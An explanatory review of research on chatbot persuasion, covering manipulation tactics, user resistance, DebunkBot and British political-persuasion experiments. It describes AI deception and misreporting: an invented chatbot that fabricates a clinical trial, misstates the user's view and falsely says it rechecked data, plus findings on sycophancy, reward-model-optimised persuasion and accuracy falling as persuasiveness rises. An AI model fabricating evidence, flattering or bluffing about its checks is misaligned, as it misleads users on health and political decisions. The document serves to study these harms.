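# Persuasion tactics in AI dialogue and their effects on user resistance

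## Persuasion, manipulation and resistance

Persuasion means changing someone's beliefs or actions through communication, by fair or unfair means. Chatbots can do this using large language models (LLMs, or "models" for short), AI systems that learn from large amounts of text to produce replies in conversation. People ask chatbots for advice about health, money and politics, and in experiments a short chat has moved opinions by more than ten points on a 100-point scale. That movement comes partly from sound evidence and partly from invented studies, misstated opinions and unfounded confidence.

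In an invented exchange, Mira, who sleeps badly, tells a chatbot that she has heard about magnesium tablets but is unsure about taking them. The chatbot recommends them and cites a nonexistent 2021 trial at a Copenhagen hospital, in which 1,200 adults supposedly fell asleep twice as fast. It adds that tablets are the obvious choice because Mira has already ruled out changing her evening routine, though she has not ruled out anything. When she asks whether it is sure about the trial, it says it has just rechecked the data and the figures are correct, although it has no access to any data.

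The trial is a fabrication, which means presenting something invented as real, such as a made-up fact, quotation or personal experience. The remark about the evening routine misrepresents her perspective. This tactic includes misstating what the user, other people or the speaker thinks or has lived through, so a chatbot that wrote about its own sleepless nights would also be using it. The last reply is a bluff, which means claiming certainty or competence that the speaker lacks, or checks that the speaker has not done. These tactics can overlap. For example, an invented quotation from a sleep doctor is a fabrication that also misrepresents what the doctor thinks.

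Researchers classify these tactics differently. El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*, place false authority under deception, pressure to conform under manipulative strategies, and sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter users or agree with them to please them, under trust and rapport. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, counted eight cues, including appeals to guilt and fear, false promises and false urgency. Invented evidence is not one of the eight, so the Copenhagen trial alone would probably not be counted. Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026), in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, took a list of 17 tactics and grouped them by whether the pressure is emotional, cognitive or social. Such lists mostly sort tactics by how they influence the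 listener, whereas "fabrication" and "bluffing" describe what is wrong with the statement. Counts of manipulative replies therefore rarely match across studies.

### Rational persuasion and manipulation

El-Sayed and colleagues divide persuasion into rational persuasion and manipulation. Rational persuasion gives a person relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. Manipulation exploits biases and mental shortcuts, or misrepresents information, in ways likely to degrade the person's decision-making. If the Copenhagen trial had been real, citing it accurately would have been rational persuasion, and Mira might have formed the same opinion of magnesium. On this view, manipulation wrongs her even if the tablets work.

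Deception, which plants a false belief, is only one form of manipulation. A chatbot can also manipulate a parent by playing on their guilt, without saying anything false. Appeals to emotion are not always manipulative, since emotions can carry information that a sensible decision should take into account. Arguments can also be unfair. El-Sayed and colleagues treat reasoning in technical language that the listener cannot follow as disguised manipulation.

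They also concede that the distinction is hard to apply in practice. Their example is a fitness coach who cites proven health benefits while shaming the client's body. Philosophers disagree about whether manipulation has to be covert, which matters for chatbots whose users already suspect the chatbot is trying to influence them.

In ordinary use, most chatbot persuasion looks rational. *Spontaneous Persuasion* (2026), an audit of everyday conversations, found that logical appeals and evidence were the most common techniques. Logical appeal led in three of four topic areas. In the fourth, mental health, replies leaned towards emotion and reframing the user's situation. A tally of techniques records the form of an argument, not whether it is sound, so a reply that cited an invented trial would still count as using evidence.

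### Mistakes and deception

A model can also produce a falsehood without any persuasive purpose, which is usually called hallucination. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) compares models to students in a hard exam, arguing that models guess because training and testing reward guessing over admitting ignorance. The Copenhagen trial could be such a guess, or it could come from a chatbot whose operator sells supplements and has instructed it to promote them, and Mira would see the same sentence in both cases.

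Whether the second case is lying depends on what one is willing to attribute to a model. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025), a test of honesty, uses a traditional definition in which a liar states something they believe is false and intends the listener to accept it. The test therefore compares what a model states with what it otherwise appears to believe. It scores accuracy separately, since a model can have correct beliefs and still be dishonest about them. *When Do Large Language Models Exhibit Unsolicited Deception?* (2025) leaves out intention and defines deception as a misrepresentation that can cause some behaviour in the recipient, typically to the deceiver's benefit. Researchers who study animal behaviour use similar definitions, also to avoid having to attribute intentions.

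Shanahan and colleagues (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, argue that a chatbot plays characters and has no literal beliefs or intentions, but they still distinguish between kinds of false answer by regenerating the reply several times. If the details change, such as a trial moving from Copenhagen to Toronto and its 1,200 adults becoming 300, the model is making things up. If the same wrong answer keeps coming back, the model has probably absorbed wrong or outdated information. For example, a model that finished training before the 2022 football World Cup will keep naming France as champions.

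Deception may look just as stable within one conversation, but the false claims should vary across several, because a deceiver has to tell different people different things. A dishonest car dealer misleads one buyer about the car's age and another about its mileage, depending on what each already knows. Comparing conversations is a limited test, because Shanahan and colleagues were mainly considering models without the later training that turns them into assistants, and a user in the middle of a chat about sleep is unlikely to try it. The terms "fabrication" and "bluffing" are therefore best used only to describe what a reply presents as real or certain. Claims about the system's aims need further evidence, such as the operator's instructions.

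The wording of a reply reveals little about whether it is correct. Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026), in *Wrong with Confidence*, put 142 factual questions to five models that anyone can download. They asked each question once in full and once without the detail that made it answerable, such as asking about a chief's tribe without naming the chief. When the detail was missing, the models asked for clarification or declined to answer about a third of the time. They answered the rest, and 52% of those answers were wrong, compared with 39% for the full questions.

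Across both versions, 75% of wrong answers contained no hedge such as "I think" or "might". That figure includes plain statements and even answers containing "likely", and only about 2% of wrong answers used words like "definitely". So most were errors stated plainly, not full bluffs like that of Mira's chatbot, which claimed to have done a check it never did. The models hedged more often when they were wrong than when they were right (25% against 11%), but too rarely for a user to rely on hedging as a sign of error.

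### How people resist

Resistance is what a person does to keep a belief or decision when someone tries to change it. Psychologists studied it in advertising, health campaigns and politics long before chatbots. *Strategies and motives for resistance to persuasion* (Fransen, Smit and Verlegh, 2015) groups the strategies identified in that work into four clusters: avoidance, contesting, biased processing and empowerment.

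Avoidance means staying away from the message, as television viewers do when they switch channels at the start of the commercials. Mira closes the chat, or never brings up her sleep because she knows the message will follow.

Contesting means challenging the message, its source or its tactics. If Mira answers that she took magnesium for a month and slept no better, she is counterarguing, or disputing the claim itself with reasons or evidence. She could instead challenge the source by objecting that the chatbot is on a supplement shop's website. This takes less effort than counterarguing, since she has only one cue to weigh. Or she could challenge the tactic by writing that the chatbot is rushing her.

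In biased processing, a person takes in a message but distorts it. Mira might accept the trial's result but decide that it applies only to other people. Smokers do this when they grant that smoking causes lung cancer but add that the disease does not run in their family. People also change how much importance they give to different considerations. Fransen and colleagues describe committed supporters of Bill Clinton who, on hearing of the Lewinsky affair, placed less value on honesty in a politician and more on intelligence.

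People who resist through empowerment strengthen their confidence in themselves or their existing view instead of challenging the message. Mira goes over her reasons for disliking tablets, texts a sister who feels the same way, or writes that nobody is going to change her mind.

Fransen and colleagues propose links between the strategies and three motives. They expect that people who fear deception will mostly contest, people who are reluctant to change will turn to biased processing and empowerment, and people who feel their freedom is under threat will contest or empower themselves. They also propose that any of the motives can lead to avoidance if the person sees the attempt coming. When the paper appeared, they knew of no study that had tested these links.

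Resistance can also begin before the message arrives. Forewarning people of a persuasion attempt encourages them to counterargue, more so if they have time to prepare. Inoculation also shows them a manipulative tactic, or a weak form of it, in advance. Smith and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which inoculation and forewarning strengthened resistance by roughly 0.35 to 0.43 standard deviations, a modest but useful effect.

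Reactance is the urge to push back when one's freedom to choose seems threatened. Researchers usually measure it by anger and unfavourable thoughts about the message. *Reactance to Social Authority in a Sugar Reduction Informational Video*, a trial with 4,013 participants, measured the threat with items such as whether the message "tried to pressure me", and the anger by asking whether the message left viewers irritated or annoyed. If the urge is strong enough, the person ends up further from the speaker's position than before, a backfire that Fransen and colleagues call a boomerang effect.

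Tone alone can provoke reactance. In *Polite But Boring?*, Cox, Wester and van Berkel (2026) asked 158 people to imagine everyday situations, such as planning a meal of burger and fries, and then gave them a chatbot's advice. One version told them what they should not eat and what they should eat instead. Another asked whether they had considered something with more vegetables. The blunt version provoked more reactance and weaker intentions to follow the advice, although both versions steered people towards much the same food. Participants also found the polite chatbot rather dull. Because the situations were imaginary, the experiment measured intentions rather than behaviour.

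Studying resistance in real dialogue requires more specific labels. In *RESPER*, Dutt, Sinha and colleagues (2021) adapted the four clusters into seven labels. They applied these to 800 human conversations about haggling over a price and 530 in which one online worker tried to persuade another to give part of their pay to the charity Save the Children. The table shows how often the people asked to donate used each kind of resistance.

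| Label | Example | Share of turns |
|---|---|---|
| Information inquiry | "What percentage of the money goes to the children?" | 7.2% |
| Personal choice | "I prefer to volunteer my time" | 2.5% |
| Counterargument | "There are other people who are richer" | 2.3% |
| Source derogation | "My money probably won't go to the right place" | 2.2% |
| Hesitance | Waiting for a pay cheque to arrive | 1.8% |
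| Self-pity | "I have my own children" | 1.6% |
| Self-assertion | "Not today" | 0.9% |
| No resistance | Greetings, agreement, small talk | 81.6% |

Self-assertion and information inquiry were both associated with refusing to donate. The first result is close to circular, because self-assertion in this scheme means refusing outright. The second is more interesting, since it suggests that people can express doubt as a polite question. Counterarguing showed no clear link with refusal.

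Those conversations were between people. Smith and colleagues have since coded 1,927 messages that users wrote to a manipulative chatbot, and found 16 kinds of response. Disputing the chatbot's claims was about six times as common as challenging its motives. All the users had a display warning them about manipulation, so the mix of responses may differ among people with no warning.

### Measuring a change of mind

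In most experiments on AI persuasion, participants rate a claim, often from 0 to 100, then talk to a chatbot and rate the claim again. The belief shift is the difference between the two ratings, counted as positive if the participant moved towards the chatbot's position and negative if they moved away. Someone who goes from 40 to 55 on a claim the chatbot supports has a shift of +15.

In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) randomly assigned 1,500 British adults to three groups, which all talked to the same chatbot as it argued for a policy. The first group saw no label, the second saw a label identifying the chatbot as AI, and the third saw that label along with the chatbot's persuasive instructions. Support for the policy rose by 12.6, 13.1 and 6.3 points respectively. Because assignment was random, the smaller rise in the third group can be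 attributed to disclosing the instructions. Reactance theory predicts that such disclosure would increase both counterarguing and anger. The third group did counterargue more than the group that saw only the label, but its anger did not reliably rise.

The 12.6 points are a weaker kind of evidence than the gap between the groups. Everyone in the experiment talked to the persuasive chatbot, so some of the rise could come from people guessing what the researchers hoped to see, or from the ordinary wobble of answering the same question twice. Isolating the chatbot's own effect takes a control group that does not get its arguments:

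effect = average shift with the chatbot − average shift in the control group

The meaning of a result depends on what the control group does. Akbulut and colleagues gave their control group a set of cards that leaned the same way as the chatbot, so their comparison measures the effect of conversation beyond that of one-sided reading. On health questions, however, a model with a covert goal but no instruction to manipulate was less likely than the cards to strengthen a belief people already leaned towards.

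The same average shift in opinion can come from very different levels of resistance. Suppose 25 of 100 people move 40 points towards the chatbot's position and the other 75 resist and do not move. The average shift is (25 × 40 + 75 × 0) / 100 = 10 points. It would also be 10 if everyone moved 10 points and nobody resisted, or if half moved 30 points towards the chatbot's position and half moved 10 points away, in which case the attempt backfired on 50 people.

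The standard deviation, which measures spread, is about 17 in the first case, 0 in the second and 20 in the third. In Smith and colleagues' experiment, people who got no warning shifted by an average of 15.3 points, with a standard deviation of 25, so they cannot all have moved by about 15 points.

An alternative is to count the people whose views changed. Akbulut and colleagues recorded a "flip" when someone crossed the midpoint of 50 to the side the chatbot argued for, and a "strengthening" when someone who was neutral or already leaned that way moved further. Counting flips ignores the size of the change, so a move from 49 to 51 counts but a move from 10 to 45 does not. They also checked whether people would act, for instance by signing a petition or giving up part of a bonus payment.

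A rating taken straight after a chat cannot show whether a change lasts, so researchers have to ask again later. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr cite earlier experiments in which the effects of a chat sometimes persisted for weeks. Most designs also leave out avoidance almost entirely. Outside an experiment, a user can close the window after the first reply, but Rauchfleisch and Jungherr required two rounds of conversation before participants could move on, and Akbulut and colleagues required five.

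### Resisting well and resisting badly

A shift of zero does not show why a person didn't change her mind. She may have found a flaw in the argument, or she may not have read it. She may have started so close to the chatbot's position that the scale could not record any further movement towards it. The claim she resisted may also have been true. Fransen and colleagues point out that people resist even messages that serve their own interests. For example, a smoker can effectively resist a health warning by explaining away the risk of cancer.

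Suppose Mira rejects the Copenhagen trial because she looked for it and found no record. That is better resistance than rejecting it because she believes chatbots always lie, which would also lead her to reject a real trial. Smith and colleagues worry that warnings could encourage this kind of blanket distrust. In their experiment, trust in AI in general fell on nearly every measure, both among people who saw warnings during the chat and among people who learned of the manipulation only afterwards.

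To distinguish the two kinds of resistance, an experiment would need to present the same people with true and false claims and compare how far each shifts their views. Someone who moves 20 points when a chatbot cites a real trial but only 2 when it cites an invented one is resisting well, while someone who moves 2 points in both cases may just distrust chatbots.

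## DebunkBot and the people it did not persuade

In the most prominent experiment on chatbot persuasion, the chatbot mostly argued for the truth. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, studied 2,190 Americans who believed in a conspiracy theory. A short conversation with GPT-4 Turbo, then one of OpenAI's leading models, cut belief by about 20%, and the drop was still there two months later. The chatbot is now a public website called DebunkBot.

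Costello and colleagues suspected that standard rebuttals of conspiracy theories tend to fail because believers often know their subject well and each favours different evidence. A model could respond to whatever evidence the person brought up. Many psychologists would have predicted that this would fail too, because on one popular account people hold conspiracy theories to meet a need, such as the need to feel in control, and evidence doesn't meet that need.

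### Eight minutes with GPT-4 Turbo

Each participant described a theory in their own words and explained what had convinced them. The model condensed this into a one-sentence claim, which the participant rated from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true). The researchers left out anyone who rated their own theory below 50. They randomly assigned 60% of the rest to discuss the theory with the model for three rounds, which took about eight minutes. The other 40% talked to it about firefighters, American healthcare, or whether cats are better than dogs. Everyone knew they were talking to an AI.

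In the first of two studies, belief fell 16.8 points more among people who discussed their theory than in the control group, and in the second it fell 12.3 points more. Costello recalls in Carnegie Mellon University's *DebunkBot Uses AI to Make Belief In Conspiracy Theories Crumble* that the effect was four to five times larger than the team had expected, so they rechecked all the data.

The 20% drop is relative to participants' starting belief, which was high. In the first study, average belief fell from about 84 to roughly 66, still above the midpoint. About 27% of those who discussed their theory ended below the midpoint, compared with 2% of the control group.

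The researchers contacted participants from the first study again after ten days and after two months, and found no significant rebound in belief. By two months, about a third had dropped out. The dropouts had started with much the same beliefs as those who stayed, but people who disliked the conversation may still have been less willing to come back.

Belief in other conspiracy theories also fell by about three points. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment* (2025) points out that such changes could come from people relying on the chatbot rather than becoming better at judging claims.

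Evidence about behaviour is more limited. Participants said they would be more willing to unfollow accounts that promoted their theory, but the researchers did not check whether they did. The researchers also tried to measure something closer to action by asking GPT-4 Turbo to write a petition against each person's theory for that person to sign. But when other people read 404 of these petitions, they judged that fewer than half opposed the theory. For example, the petition written for someone who thought the government was hiding aliens called for more openness about aliens.

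A professional fact-checker checked 128 of the chatbot's claims and rated 127 true, one misleading and none false. The claims came from example conversations on the 11 main types of theory, a small sample of everything the chatbot wrote. Still, a chatbot that regularly invented evidence would probably have done worse. So the people who resisted were mostly rejecting true claims, unlike Mira when she doubted the Copenhagen trial.

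In the second study, 1.2% of participants had named a conspiracy that really happened, such as MK Ultra, the CIA's mind-control experiments. The chatbot did not measurably lower their belief, but with so few people, the estimate ranges from a 39-point fall to a 52-point rise. The result is therefore only weak evidence that the method leaves true beliefs intact.

### What the chatbot did without instructions

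In a one-paragraph prompt, the researchers told the model to "very effectively persuade" the user to drop the theory, working from the user's own reasoning, and to use simple language to help people reflect. They also gave the model the user's rating and reasons. The prompt contained no instruction to be truthful, cite evidence or be friendly.

To find out how the model argued, Costello and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo rate the transcripts. By its ratings, 83% of conversations made extensive use of alternative explanations backed by evidence, while most used rapport-building only moderately. These ratings are weak evidence, because the same model held the conversations, proposed the tactics and did the rating. Costello and colleagues warn that they had not validated the results. The list of tactics also left out flattery and invented evidence, so the ratings could not have revealed either.

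Wardle, Brown and Scales (2026), in *A Research Agenda for Studying LLM‐Powered Persuasion Technology to Mitigate Misinformation*, observe that DebunkBot often used the techniques of motivational interviewing, a counselling method for helping people find their own reasons to change. It asked open questions, affirmed what users said, reflected their views back to them and summarised. They do not know why a model would do this so consistently without being told to, and say that finding out would require comparing prompts and models.

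*Debunkbot Analysis* (Dollman, 2025) describes a conversation on the public website about whether the COVID-19 virus leaked from a laboratory in Wuhan. One of the chatbot's replies began, "You bring up important points about trust in large organizations", and the next began by appreciating Dollman's candour. Dollman found the tone too much like customer service and suspected that the people most in need of debunking would find it patronising.

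Some of this is ordinary courtesy, and some of the affirmations may be fair, since large organisations do not always deserve trust. But a chatbot instructed to refute a belief has a tactical reason to praise the arguments for it. It also may not appreciate someone's candour when it says it does, which would mildly misrepresent its own perspective.

The friendliness alone probably did little to persuade people. *Just the facts*, a follow-up experiment with 1,297 participants, compared eight versions of the debunking conversation. The effect disappeared only when the model had to persuade people without presenting counterevidence. Participants who felt persuaded also mostly credited the evidence and reasoning, although people may prefer to think that evidence persuaded them.

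Counterevidence may not be the only way to weaken people's conviction. In *Using an AI-powered “street epistemologist” chatbot and reflection tasks*, conviction also weakened after a chatbot prompted believers to reflect on the uncertainties in their theory. The two results can both be right, because asking people what they are unsure of is different from pressing them to change their minds without giving a reason.

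In another conversation, Dollman ran into a more worrying feature of the design. Dollman suggested that ketogenic diets might have benefits beyond cutting calories, and gave this a 55% chance of being true, but the chatbot argued as if Dollman had been certain of something absurd. Its instructions fixed which side it would argue before the user had made a case, and did not allow for the user being roughly right. Whoever writes the prompt can also make the chatbot argue the opposite side, as the same team later did by having models promote conspiracy theories.

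### Why people resisted

Belief fell by only about six points among participants who said a theory was extremely important to their view of the world. It also fell less among those who distrusted AI or institutions than among others. Still, Costello and colleagues estimated that people with minimal trust in AI typically lowered their belief by about ten points.

These figures show who resisted but not what they objected to. In *"Stupid robot" or "enlightening, smart technology"?* (2026), Brown, Wardle and Scales used statistical modelling and close reading to look for the objections in the transcripts. Resistance was central among the participants most invested in their theory, and much of it was aimed at the chatbot.

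Some users called DebunkBot naive. One wrote that it "takes anything that is written out or told to you as the truth". Another complained that it saw "everything as sunshine and rainbows". Wardle and colleagues call this negative anthropomorphism, in which people attribute a human failing to the machine and dismiss its arguments because of it. Earlier research had concentrated on the opposite case, in which people trust a machine more because it seems human.

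The charge that a chatbot is gullible is hard to answer. A user can accept that the chatbot is sincere and still discount every claim it makes, because a gullible speaker would repeat claims whether or not they were true. The charge has some basis, since models do learn errors from their training text, but it lets the user reject true and false claims alike without examining them. In the terms Fransen and colleagues use, the user is contesting the source rather than the content.

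Other users distrusted the evidence more than they distrusted the chatbot. One was "not as quick to trust official government sources" as proof of transparency. This makes some sense for a theory about a government cover-up, because a government document is poor evidence that the government is honest. The chatbot would have needed evidence from someone the user trusted, rather than more government documents.

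Some respondents made a third, political complaint, arguing a version of "All AI chatbots are programmed by liberals". The chatbot did have an assigned agenda, which was to argue against whichever theory the user had named, but the fact-checker found no liberal or conservative slant in the 128 claims.

Some participants were angry. One wrote, "I can't argue with a computer." Another was "sick of talking to a pile of wires and electrical impulses" and told DebunkBot to go away. Others who were not persuaded said only that their minds had not changed. By contrast, a participant who had wondered about the Illuminati wrote that DebunkBot had given them the first response they'd ever had that made logical sense.

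*Dialogues with Large Language Models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, an experiment with 955 participants, found that belief also fell when people thought the AI was human, so objections to talking to a computer may matter less than they sound. The reason someone gives for resisting may not be the cause. A person who is losing an argument with an AI may start insulting it, and would have insulted a human too. Wardle and colleagues quote these complaints without counting them, so it is unclear which were common.

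### Backfire

Wardle and colleagues worry that some of the angry participants left with stronger beliefs than they came with. The quotations alone cannot show this, because an angry person's belief may have strengthened, weakened or stayed the same.

In *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios*, Wise, Zhou and colleagues (2025) had 336 Americans discuss the US defence budget with one of three chatbots. One argued for more spending, one for less, and one stayed neutral. Participants rated their preferred level of spending before and after, from 1 (substantially decrease) to 8 (substantially increase). The researchers told the two persuasive chatbots to steer people subtly by appealing to their values, and designed all three to use only accurate facts.

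Wise and colleagues report that about a third of conservatives (12 of 35) resisted the chatbot arguing for spending cuts, and over half of liberals (32 of 62) resisted the one arguing for increases. They describe both as backfire and suggest that it may be more common when a chatbot challenges someone's values than when it corrects a fact. The ratings give little support for this. The table shows how many people in each group changed their preferred level of spending.

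| Participants | Chatbot | Raised | Unchanged | Lowered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 62 liberals | Argued for more spending | 23 | 32 | 7 |
| 68 liberals | Neutral | 9 | 50 | 9 |
| 35 conservatives | Argued for less spending | 12 | 15 | 8 |
| 35 conservatives | Neutral | 9 | 20 | 6 |

The 32 liberals are the ones whose ratings did not change. Only seven (11%) moved away from the chatbot's position, while 13% of liberals who talked to the neutral chatbot lowered their rating. Over a third of the liberals moved towards higher spending, compared with 13% in the neutral group.

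Wise and colleagues counted the 32 participants as backfires because of what those participants wrote. One told the chatbot in capital letters that it was totally wrong, and said afterwards that the discussion had "crystalized my thinking" but that their choice had not changed at all. This person may well have become more confident, which the spending scale did not measure. The scale could also have missed some hardening of views, because many liberals started at the lowest rating and could go no lower. Even so, an unchanged rating with a longer explanation is resistance, and calling it backfire makes the attempt at persuasion look more harmful than the evidence shows.

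Among conservatives, 12 moved away from the position of the chatbot that argued for cuts, and 9 of the 35 who used the neutral chatbot moved in the same direction. With groups this small, a difference of three people could easily be chance. The paper is also inconsistent about the 12, because one passage says that eight of them chose a lower rating.

The test of values was not very clean either. Both persuasive chatbots were prompted to appeal to fiscal conservatism, one by stressing lower deficits and the other by defending essential spending. Liberals who argued with the second chatbot faced a policy that many of them disliked, but it is less clear that it appealed to different values from the first. The analysis also leaves out 178 of the 514 people recruited, because of connection errors, unfinished surveys or too few messages, so it would miss anyone who left in disgust.

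One conversation does show how an argument can backfire. A conservative participant initially favoured fairly low defence spending, and the chatbot told them that money saved on the military could go to border security. The participant then focused on illegal immigration as the real problem and, for that reason, ended up wanting to spend more on defence.

The wider evidence on backfire is disputed. As Wise and colleagues recount, Nyhan and Reifler reported in 2010 that corrections in news stories sometimes strengthened a false belief among people politically inclined to hold it. Wood and Porter later tested corrections on thousands of people across dozens of polarised issues and found that beliefs generally moved towards the facts. Their 2019 study predates chatbots like these.

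*When Truth Misleads* (2026) reports that belief moved away from the truth in 39.3% of observations after one kind of fact-check, with the highest rate (50%) among moderate sceptics. After a version framed to suit people's attitudes to institutions, the rate was 13.6%. On the DebunkBot website, according to Dollman, 17% of users became more certain of their theory, 61% became less certain and 23% stayed the same.

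Both sets of figures include the ordinary variation between two ratings, which can be large. In the defence-spending experiment, a quarter of conservatives raised their rating after talking to a chatbot that was not arguing for anything. The gap between the two versions in *When Truth Misleads* is more interesting because it suggests that how a correction is framed affects how often people move away from it.

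The website has no control group, and its visitors are unusual. They chose to argue with a bot whose name implies that they believe bunk, some were probably trolling, and about a third of those who finished withheld their data. The 23% who did not change include people who rated their theory at 0 both times and so never believed it.

Costello and colleagues' experiment could provide a better test because it had a control group. If discussing a theory hardened some people's belief, the share whose rating rose should be larger among people who discussed one than among those who talked about cats and dogs. But the main results and the subgroup estimates, in which belief fell by 7 to 21 points, are averages, which can hide increases in some people's belief.

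A bad experience could also do harm without strengthening the original belief. Wardle and colleagues ask what happens to someone who concludes from one argument that all chatbots are biased. In a supplementary sample of 101 people, Costello and colleagues found that trust in AI rose by a little under half a standard deviation after the debunking conversation. But the sample had no control group, and a minority could have come away trusting AI less even though the average rose. Trust fell in Smith and colleagues' experiment, where users learned that the chatbot had manipulated them.

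### Transcripts and trials

Wardle and colleagues think the field relies too heavily on randomised trials that measure belief before and after. Ratings alone do not show why someone resisted. The treatment also differs from person to person, because what the chatbot writes depends on each person's replies. In Costello and colleagues' experiment, the model produced about 1.4 million words from one paragraph of instructions.

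They therefore want researchers to read transcripts closely and to ask users beforehand what they think a chatbot is and whose interests it serves. They also want the experiment repeated with different prompts and models, and in more places, since nearly all such studies have been in English and in richer countries.

They accept that trials remain essential for detecting an effect. Random assignment can isolate the effect of the conversation even if every conversation is different, as long as the same prompt and model produce them all. Trials can also test what one part of a treatment contributes, as *Just the facts* did by removing the counterevidence.

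Transcripts are a poor guide to whether anyone was persuaded. Dollman found that many users' last messages were just "thanks" or "bye". Someone who grumbles throughout may still lower their belief rating from 90 to 60, but a reader with only the transcript would think they had resisted. The same problem arose with the 32 liberals in the defence-spending experiment, whose messages suggested a backfire that their ratings did not show.

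The complaints in the transcripts would be a good starting point for new trials. Researchers could randomly vary whether the chatbot relies on government sources or praises the user's reasoning, then measure how many people call it naive and how many change their minds. The people coding the transcripts should not know which version of the chatbot produced them or how the ratings changed.

Wardle and colleagues also want more care for participants who react badly. They suggest follow-up assessments and, in some cases, excluding people whose beliefs seem likely to harden. Standard debriefing was developed for studies in which people read one misleading article or post, and it may not be enough after a personal argument lasting several rounds. Publishing the transcripts is also risky, because people disclose a good deal about their health and politics while arguing, and someone may still recognise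 them after their names are removed.

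## Political persuasion in Britain: more claims, less accuracy

The fact-checker who examined DebunkBot's claims found almost nothing false, but models arguing about British politics were less reliable. *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, December 2025) reports that the changes that made these models more persuasive usually also made them less accurate.

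Three experiments covered 76,977 British adults, 19 models and 707 political issues. Each participant discussed an issue with a model instructed to argue for one side, and rated statements of political opinion before and after. Participants could leave after two exchanges without losing pay, but on average they stayed for seven, or about nine minutes. The belief shifts below are relative to a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

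### What made the models more persuasive

Some participants read a 200-word argument written by a model instead of talking to one. Reading the argument moved opinion by six or seven points. Talking to OpenAI's GPT-4o moved it 2.9 points more than reading did, and talking to the larger GPT-4.5 moved it 3.6 points more. About 40% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained a month later.

Larger models were modestly more persuasive. Each tenfold increase in the computation used to train a model was associated with an extra 1.6 points. The pattern was clearest among models that the researchers had trained for conversation themselves, all in the same way. Size predicted persuasiveness poorly among models that companies had finished training with their own methods. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o beat the August 2024 version by 3.5 points, more than the researchers would expect from a hundredfold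 increase in computation, although the two were probably the same size. OpenAI's later training presumably explains the gap, but outsiders cannot see what the company changed.

Hackenburg and colleagues also trained models to persuade, in two ways. In the first, a model learned to imitate the most persuasive conversations from the first experiment, which made no clear difference. The second used a separate reward model, trained on 56,283 conversations to predict how far a reply would shift someone's belief. At each turn the persuading model drafted at least 12 replies, and the reward model picked the most promising. This added 2.3 points for two versions of Llama, a model anyone can download.

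The smaller version of Llama can run on a laptop. Hackenburg and colleagues report that the reward model raised its effect from about 6 points to 9, level with the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Someone running a scam or a covert political campaign would therefore not need access to a leading company's model or have to get around its safeguards.

Personalisation made the models more persuasive by an average of 0.4 points, much less than many people had feared. The researchers gave some models the participant's initial rating and reasons, and in some versions also trained them on details such as age and party. All the models could respond to what the participant wrote during the chat, so this gain reflects only the benefit of knowing more about the participant in advance.

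The last comparison was between eight instructions on how to argue. An instruction to provide facts and evidence produced a shift of 10.6 points, against 8.3 for the plain instruction "Be as persuasive as you can". Two techniques that human campaigners use, moral reframing (arguing from the listener's own values) and deep canvassing (drawing out the listener's experiences), did worse than the plain instruction. Models may be bad at these techniques, or people may doubt that a machine's empathy is real.

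| Change | Extra belief shift (points) |
|---|---|
| Conversation instead of a written message | 2.9 to 3.6 |
| Newer instead of older version of GPT-4o | 3.5 |
| Reward model choosing replies, Llama | 2.3 |
| Reward model choosing replies, companies' models | 0.6 |
| Imitating persuasive conversations | 0.3 (could be chance) |
| Instruction to use facts, compared with the plain instruction | 2.3 |
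| Ten times more training computation | 1.6 |
| Personalisation | 0.4 |

### More claims, and more of them wrong

The changes that increased persuasion most also tended to increase the number of checkable claims, such as statistics or the dates of laws. When instructed to use facts, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 such claims per conversation, compared with fewer than 10 under the other instructions. Each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. Among the companies' models, the number of claims accounted for an estimated 75% of the variation in persuasiveness across settings.

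This is good evidence, but not proof, that claims make replies more persuasive. The researchers randomly assigned the instructions, not the number of claims, and replies with more facts may also have been longer or better organised, which could explain some of the effect. Across the eight instructions, the correlation between claims and persuasion was strong (0.77), but with so few instructions the plausible range was 0.09 to 0.99.

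Hackenburg and colleagues used a model with web search to score the accuracy of 466,769 claims on a scale from 0 to 100. On a sample, its scores agreed closely with those of professional fact-checkers. The average score was 77, and 81% of claims scored above 50, the threshold for counting as accurate. That threshold is lenient because a substantially wrong claim can pass.

Models were less accurate in the settings that made them most persuasive. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to use facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. For GPT-4.5, the figures were 56% and 70% in one experiment, and 72% and 82% in another. The newer GPT-4o was also about 13 percentage points less accurate than the older one. Using the reward model reduced the Llama models' accuracy by only two points, while imitating past conversations raised it by nearly five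 points but did not make them more persuasive.

The researchers estimated that a chatbot combining the most effective settings would move opinion by 15.9 points on average, and by 26.1 among people who started out opposed. It would make 22.5 checkable claims per conversation, 30% of them inaccurate. The average chatbot in the experiments made 5.6, of which 16% were inaccurate. Inaccurate claims would therefore rise from about one per conversation to about seven, and accurate claims from about five to sixteen, with nothing to help the user tell them apart.

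Some of the inaccurate claims were probably fabricated, and others may have been outdated or garbled figures. The fact-checking did not distinguish between these. A likely reason for the drop in accuracy is that a model has a limited number of well-documented facts on any issue, and it guesses when instructed to provide more.

### Whether falsehood itself persuades

The false claims might have made the models more persuasive, since an invented statistic can be more striking than a real one, or they might have been a by-product of making so many claims. Hackenburg and colleagues tested this by telling the largest Llama model to use fabricated information. It became no more persuasive, which they take as some evidence that the false claims were a by-product.

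The test was weak because the instruction hardly changed what the model wrote. The share of inaccurate claims rose by 2.5 percentage points, or half an extra inaccurate claim in a conversation with 20 claims. In a second, more informative analysis across all the settings, making more inaccurate claims was not associated with greater persuasion after the researchers controlled for the total number of claims.

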